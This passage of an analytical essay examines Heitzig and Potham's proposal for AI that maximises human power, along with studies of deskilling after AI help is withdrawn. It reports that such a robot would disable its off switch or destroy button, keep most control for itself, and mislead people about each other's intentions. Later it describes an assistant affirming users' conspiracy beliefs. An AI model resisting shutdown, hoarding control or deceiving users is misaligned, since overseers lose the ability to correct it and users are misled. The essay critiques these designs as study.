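The robot would therefore hand over the keys if its chance of failing exceeded about 11 per cent, roughly half the threshold for averaged bits. Raising one of the three exponents to 2 lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent.

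Small risks matter more when the robot plans further ahead. Suppose it might break down permanently at any step, and each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. The keys then score better if the chance of a breakdown is above about 0.13 per cent per step, because without them she might spend many later steps stuck in one room.

The same fractions offer some protection to bystanders, such as the manager's colleagues who could never find a free meeting room. If two people can each reach two goals, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one person with only one goal she can reach, her fraction alone becomes 1, so no gain to the other person can make up for it. But this protection also covers choices that someone has only because the robot supplies them.

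### A robot that plans for its own failure

In the keys example, the chance of failure affects the result only if the robot's model of the world includes it. If the model assumes that the robot will always be available, the formula gives no weight to what people could do without the robot. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their objective would need additional tweaks to reduce dependence on the system, and they sketch two in an appendix.

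The simpler one adds a chance, at every step, that the robot will stop working, either temporarily or permanently. They say this chance should be greater than the rate at which the robot discounts the future. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the assumed chance of failure must be above 1 per cent per step. They don't explain this choice, but it means the robot plans as if it will probably break down within the hundred or so steps that matter most to it. In the keys example, 1 per cent is about eight times the failure rate needed to make the robot hand over the keys.

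The other change adds a chance that the robot will become permanently corrupted and start trying to reduce human power. A robot that planned for this would have a reason to give people things that a hostile machine could not easily take back, and might also have a reason to protect an off switch from its future self. Heitzig and Potham haven't worked through an example of either change or tested whether a robot with these changes would behave as they hope.

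The nearest thing to a test comes from an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which simulated a robot and a person on a small grid. A locked door stood between the person and a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging because the robot had no reward for reaching that particular goal. But it didn't have to choose between leaving the door open permanently and keeping more doors under its own control, so the result doesn't show how it would handle the person's dependence on it.

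Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating their measures in larger settings and testing the approach, but it does not seem to have appeared. No independent reply to their proposal about failure seems to have appeared either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* covers how the measures relate to one another and does not claim that any of them would be a safe objective by itself. It mentions another manuscript on what a robot would do if it maximised each measure, including how the robot might manipulate the list of goals used to score it.

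Planning for failure is an improvement as an answer to the causal claim, since it gives the robot a reason to limit people's dependence. It would also give the robot a reason to teach. But it works only if the robot's model of the world includes how people become dependent. A shopkeeper slowly forgetting how to do her own accounts is much harder to model than a key. If the model assumes that she could take over again tomorrow, the robot will treat doing everything for her as safe. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

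Designers also have to choose the assumed chance of failure, which is both a prediction about the machine and a decision about how much to let people depend on it. With no chance of failure, the robot counts only what people can do with its help. If failure is almost certain, it counts little except what they can do alone, and has hardly any reason to provide help that doesn't last. Such a robot might spend the morning training a disabled woman to dress herself when she would rather have help and get to work. She may have good reasons to accept some dependence, but Heitzig and Potham's proposal has the designer choose the assumed chance of failure for her.

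### Commitments that the robot chooses

A robot that won't give people direct control over something they need could at least promise to keep giving them access to it. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain assumptions, their robot would make binding commitments without anyone requiring it to.

An example from the 2025 paper illustrates the reasoning. A person with two buttons wants a robot to do either task A or task B. If the robot commits itself to doing A when she presses one button and B when she presses the other, she can get whichever she wants. With ζ at 2, and assuming she makes no mistakes, the score is 1² + 1² = 2. If the robot plans to respond in the same way but doesn't tell her, she has to press a button at random. She then has an even chance of getting the task she wants, and the score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. This is worse than having the robot ignore her and always do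 A, which scores 1.

The general proof extends this idea. It assumes one perfectly rational person, a robot that always picks the highest-scoring action, and a way for the robot to bind itself to a complete plan. It also assumes that the person thinks the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out. If the robot binds itself to the best plan it could follow without a commitment, it will behave exactly as it would have anyway, but the person can now rely on it. She can still act as she would have without the commitment, so she can't do worse, and she will usually do better.

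The result is useful because a predictable assistant is easier to work with. But the robot commits to the plan that the robot itself considers best. In the keys example with no chance of failure, it would keep the keys and promise to open all four doors. The promise would protect her against the robot changing its mind, but she would be just as helpless if the robot broke down. If the best plan involved disabling an off switch, the robot would commit to that too.

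The proof also assumes that the commitment is binding but doesn't specify what would make it so. As with the tenants' charter, it would have to be something outside the benefactor's control, such as hardware the robot couldn't alter or a contract a court would enforce against its owner. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot with their objective would welcome such a restriction if it could set the terms. Pettit's drinker, by contrast, set the terms himself when he gave his friend the key to the cabinet.

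### Why a helpful robot might disable its off switch

Heitzig and Potham also considered whether their robot would let people turn it off. In their model, a person can pause and restart the robot with one button and destroy it permanently with another. The robot can disable either button. It also estimates how often the person would use each.

In the numerical example, she has power 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. These figures are best read as numbers of goals. The 2026 paper uses its symbol for individual power, which it elsewhere measures in bits, but its calculations treat the figures as goals, as the 2025 paper does explicitly. A working pause button gives her one more option, which raises her power to 101 while the robot is running and 91 while the robot is paused.

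With the exponents set to 1, the robot compares fractions again. If it disables the pause button, the fraction is 1/100 at every step. If it leaves the button working, the fraction is 1/101 while it runs and 1/91 while it is on pause. A working button helps a little while the robot runs and hurts more while it is on pause. The two effects balance when she keeps the robot on pause about one-eleventh of the time, and Heitzig and Potham's simulation gives the same threshold. If the robot expects her to keep it on pause for longer than that, it will disable the button.

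The threshold falls quickly as she becomes more dependent. The table applies the paper's formula to other cases in which she can reach 100 goals with help and each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before.

| Goals within reach without the robot | Largest share of time on pause that the robot would accept |
|---|---|
| 99 | 100% |
| 90 | 9% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.02% |

The people with the most reason to worry about depending on the robot would have the least control over it. Someone who would be helpless without the robot can keep the pause button only if the robot predicts she will almost never press it, while someone who could manage almost as well alone can pause it whenever she likes.

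The robot is less likely to leave the destroy button working than the pause button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. In the case with powers of 100 and 90, a robot that expects to spend 5 per cent of its time on pause would leave the destroy button working only if it estimated the chance of her pressing it at below roughly 0.1 per cent per step. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of the figures, the robot would disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working.

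They mention that their robot might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it, but they aren't sure that this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased human power according to the measure. This is reasonable for someone whose life depends on a machine, just as hospitals don't put a ventilator's off switch where a patient might knock it. But people often want to turn a machine off because they think it has made a mistake, and the mistake may be about how much it is helping. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness has the strongest reason to disable its off switch, and it would do so relying on the same estimate that people have reason to doubt.

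Even when the robot leaves the button working, it does so partly because it expects the person to use it rarely. The housing official might likewise let the tenants veto his plans because he expects them to do so rarely. If they began to use the veto, he would have a reason to abolish it. By Pettit's standard, they would be under his control even while he let them keep it.

Giving people lasting power would weaken the robot's incentive to stay on. In the keys example, a robot that stands by increases the woman's reach from one room to four. By the same calculation, it would disable a pause button if it expected to be paused more than about 17 per cent of the time. Once she has three keys, she loses nothing by pausing the robot, so it has no reason to interfere with the button. Making the robot plan for its own failure could therefore make it safer to turn off and its users less dependent,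 although nobody has shown that the two effects would coincide like this in a larger system.

Designers could also put the pause button where the robot can't reach it. That would be wise whatever the robot's objective, but a robot with a reason to stay on might still try to talk people out of pressing the button.

### Who controls the switches

A robot that planned carefully for its own failure might leave people very capable and still keep more power than they had. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot gives her those at once and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. Her power rises with every box, but the robot's rises faster.

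Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power keeps growing. Under the structural claim, it could be a problem because the robot, like the New Haven teachers, keeps an advantage over the people it helps. It doesn't use its extra switches against anyone, but if its objective changed, or its owner gave it a different one, it would already control most of what was in the boxes. Planning for corruption might lead the robot to hand over more, but it would still decide what to hand over and when.

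The conceptual claim raises a different difficulty, because Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the woman with three keys the same score whether she demanded them, bargained for them or found them on the kitchen table. Changing the robot's assumptions about failure can't help if she must win the keys herself to count as empowered. If she only has to use them, she can do so by going to a room the robot wouldn't have chosen for her.

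A robot may manage even people who use their power, without their knowledge. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, each of two people would do best by holding out if the other gave way, but would rather give way than have both hold out. If they know what to expect of each other, one gives way and has a one-in-three chance of reaching his goal, while the other is certain to reach hers. The robot can do better by its own measure if it makes each of them believe that the other will hold out. Both then give way, and each has a three-in-four chance. The robot would count this as a gain in human power, though each person gave way only because it had misled them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could discourage such deception by penalising the robot when people have false beliefs about how others will behave.

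## What people can still do when AI help is withdrawn

To plan for its own failure, a robot would need a model of how people change when they rely on it. Researchers have started to measure this change in people who use today's AI by taking the AI away and testing what they can still do, much as others have done with quotas and grants.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested what happens when pupils practise mathematics with a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in the randomised trial in autumn 2023. Its four ninety-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

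A control group practised with textbooks and notes. Another group used GPT Base, which worked much like the ChatGPT of the time, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4. All the pupils then took a test without AI. The table gives the results from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with the control group | Test score without AI, compared with the control group |
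|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. These pupils probably didn't lose any mathematics they already knew, but they learned less than they would have from a textbook.

Like the tenants with the good lawyer, the GPT Tutor pupils did much better with help and no worse once it was withdrawn. They solved more than twice as many practice problems with the tutor, but this brought no measurable gain when they worked without it.

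The result suggests that the form of the help affects what people retain, though withholding answers may not explain the whole difference. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor also had input from teachers, including the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base often got the problems wrong. Some of the harm may therefore have come from pupils learning GPT Base's mistakes.

### A quarter of an hour with GPT-5

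Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided this problem by giving the AI the correct solutions. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Participants with AI could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar, and typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone, any of which they could skip without penalty.

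| Experiment | Final problems solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who had copied their answers from the AI. In the second version, the researchers screened people with a short test before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

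Adults who can subtract fractions don't forget how in 15 minutes. The control group had just done more work unaided, which may explain part of the gap. The extra skipping suggests that some people had also become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take. Some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers tested participants immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

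How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second version, 61 per cent of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who mainly wanted hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This fits the Turkish result, but people chose how to use the AI. The 12 per cent who said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent. They had worked unaided, like the control group, so their higher score suggests that they were more able or more determined from the start. People who asked for answers may have been less so, although the groups had done about equally well on the easy test beforehand.

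*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. The researchers varied what it cost participants to ask an AI for help, and people asked more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, while those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. The statistical model adjusts for differences in initial ability, but participants again chose whether to ask, so who asked wasn't random. Performance with the AI also led to overestimates of how well people would do without it. A teacher who judged pupils by homework they had done with a chatbot could likewise overestimate what they can do alone.

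In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 mostly junior programmers learning an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). They randomly assigned the programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, the group that had the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group averaged 67 per cent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that how developers used the assistant may have affected how much they learned.

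### Help that leaves something behind

Other studies have found that people learn from AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for people who had no help. This result may be so much better than the Turkish one partly because no help is easier to beat than the textbooks and notes that the Turkish control group had.

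*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which secondary pupils spent six weeks in teacher-guided after-school sessions with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They then scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than pupils randomly assigned to a control group. The control group had no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of six weeks of extra teaching.

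People don't always learn from using AI help repeatedly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes research in which people judged claims more accurately with AI help, but over several weeks became less accurate on new items they judged without it just after using it. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected neither harm nor learning after the help ended.

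A chatbot, like the father with the dictionary in Ellerman's example, can either give answers or teach someone to find them. An ordinary chatbot leaves that choice to the learner, who may be tired and want to finish her homework. The Turkish trial is better evidence that this choice matters than people's reports of their own habits, because the researchers decided which pupils got the tutor. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly argues that AI mentoring can support disadvantaged students' learning if designers forbid the AI to supply answers and make it focus on strategy and reflection.

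### Doctors who work with and without AI

The participants in most of these experiments were learning something or had used the AI for only a few minutes. Research on colonoscopy involves experts who used AI in their jobs. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to examine the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen.

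Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed.

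The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that the season, other changes in the mix of patients or a trend over time could still explain it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least five millimetres across.

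| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who expect the AI to catch polyps on some days may look less carefully on other days, then recover after some weeks without it. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

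The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. When the odds ratios are converted into percentages, the plausible results for the experienced Norwegian doctors range from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent. The trial therefore can't rule out a drop almost as large as the Polish one. The evidence about the inexperienced doctors is even weaker, because three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

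### The calculator reply

Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds, because calculators are everywhere. Losing the ability to do something without AI may matter just as little. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't consider her disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

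The colonoscopy figures show how strong this reply can be. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this is right, and that regular use of AI lowers the rate by 6 points whenever the system is off. If the system is on for a share *a* of examinations, patients as a whole are better off when

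8.1 × a > 6.0 × (1 − a), which means a > 0.43

A clinic that had the AI on for more than 43 per cent of examinations would then detect adenomas in more patients than one that never had it, even though its doctors had become worse at working alone. If the AI were always on, the lost skill would not harm patients. But if the AI gave experienced doctors no help, as in Norway, there would be no benefit to offset any loss of skill. Even where the average detection rate rose, patients examined while the system was off would be worse off.

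Some skills are useful beyond the task the tool takes over. Liu and colleagues point out that children need to master fractions before they can learn algebra, so a child who always gets the answers to fraction problems from a chatbot may later struggle with algebra too. People also need some skill to notice when the tool is wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which a programmer has to do when an AI writes the code.

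### Whether the tool stays available

Most people use AI through a company's servers, so the company can withdraw it, and companies have withdrawn models that people relied on. A pocket calculator from 1985, by contrast, still gives the same answers, and its maker can't take it back.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In late January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model again, saying only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It did so on 13 February and didn't reverse the decision.

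AI companies also cut off businesses that build products on their models. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, an AI coding program, less than a week's notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude models. Press reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic executive said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That deal collapsed, and Windsurf regained access to Claude after another company bought it in July.

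A similar dispute is still going on. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, another program for writing code, on 12 November 2026. SpaceX, which acquired Cursor, has an AI business that competes with OpenAI.

People who lost a model in these cases still had others. GPT-4o's users got GPT-5 the same day, and Windsurf could offer models from other companies. The calculator reply is therefore fairly convincing for someone who only wants working code, as long as the suppliers don't all withdraw at once, but it does little for someone who wanted GPT-4o in particular.

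In all three cases the company made the decision, and users could influence it mainly by threatening to leave. Such threats were enough in August 2025, when OpenAI reversed its decision within days. By the following January, so few people were choosing GPT-4o that OpenAI had little to lose if they left. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that institutions will treat people in much the same way once they no longer need them.

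### When people hand over their judgement

Someone who asks an AI assistant what to write to her husband and sends the reply word for word may be giving up something that a test of fractions wouldn't detect. Sharma and colleagues looked for cases like this in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

Under one definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. The definition takes her circumstances as given, so a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire disempowered. It therefore leaves out most of what the tenants gained with their seat on the housing board. Situational disempowerment also differs from dependence, because a person can keep all her abilities and still send a letter she doesn't mean.

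Conversations seldom reveal someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the AI could distort a user's beliefs or the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to it. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out the clearly irrelevant ones, and a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

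In one group, users had the AI write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. In another, users believed they were victims of a conspiracy, and the AI told them they were right.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

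Rates this low are hard to measure accurately. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076 per cent is about 1,140. If the AI wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowered the count. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

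They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent messages that the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true figures may be higher, because people who regret following the AI's instructions may never return to say so.

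The method can't show whether any of this harm lasted. Each transcript covers one conversation, and the researchers didn't follow users afterward or find out what happened in their lives. They also had no comparison group. Some users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. They sound dependent, but a transcript can't show whether they found such decisions any easier before they had the AI, which would take a withdrawal test after months of use.

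In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users gave far fewer thumbs-up to conversations in which they seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many had already noticed the mistake.

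These ratings contrast with those of Ellis and colleagues' programmers, who preferred the assistant that left more of the decisions to them. A programmer soon finds out when the code doesn't run, but someone whose assistant has wrongly told her that her sister is a narcissist may never discover the mistake.

Developers have long trained assistants on people's preferences, which could reward an assistant for flattering its users and making their decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, software that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to disempower the user. Selecting the answers that the model scored highest did little to change how often answers were disempowering.
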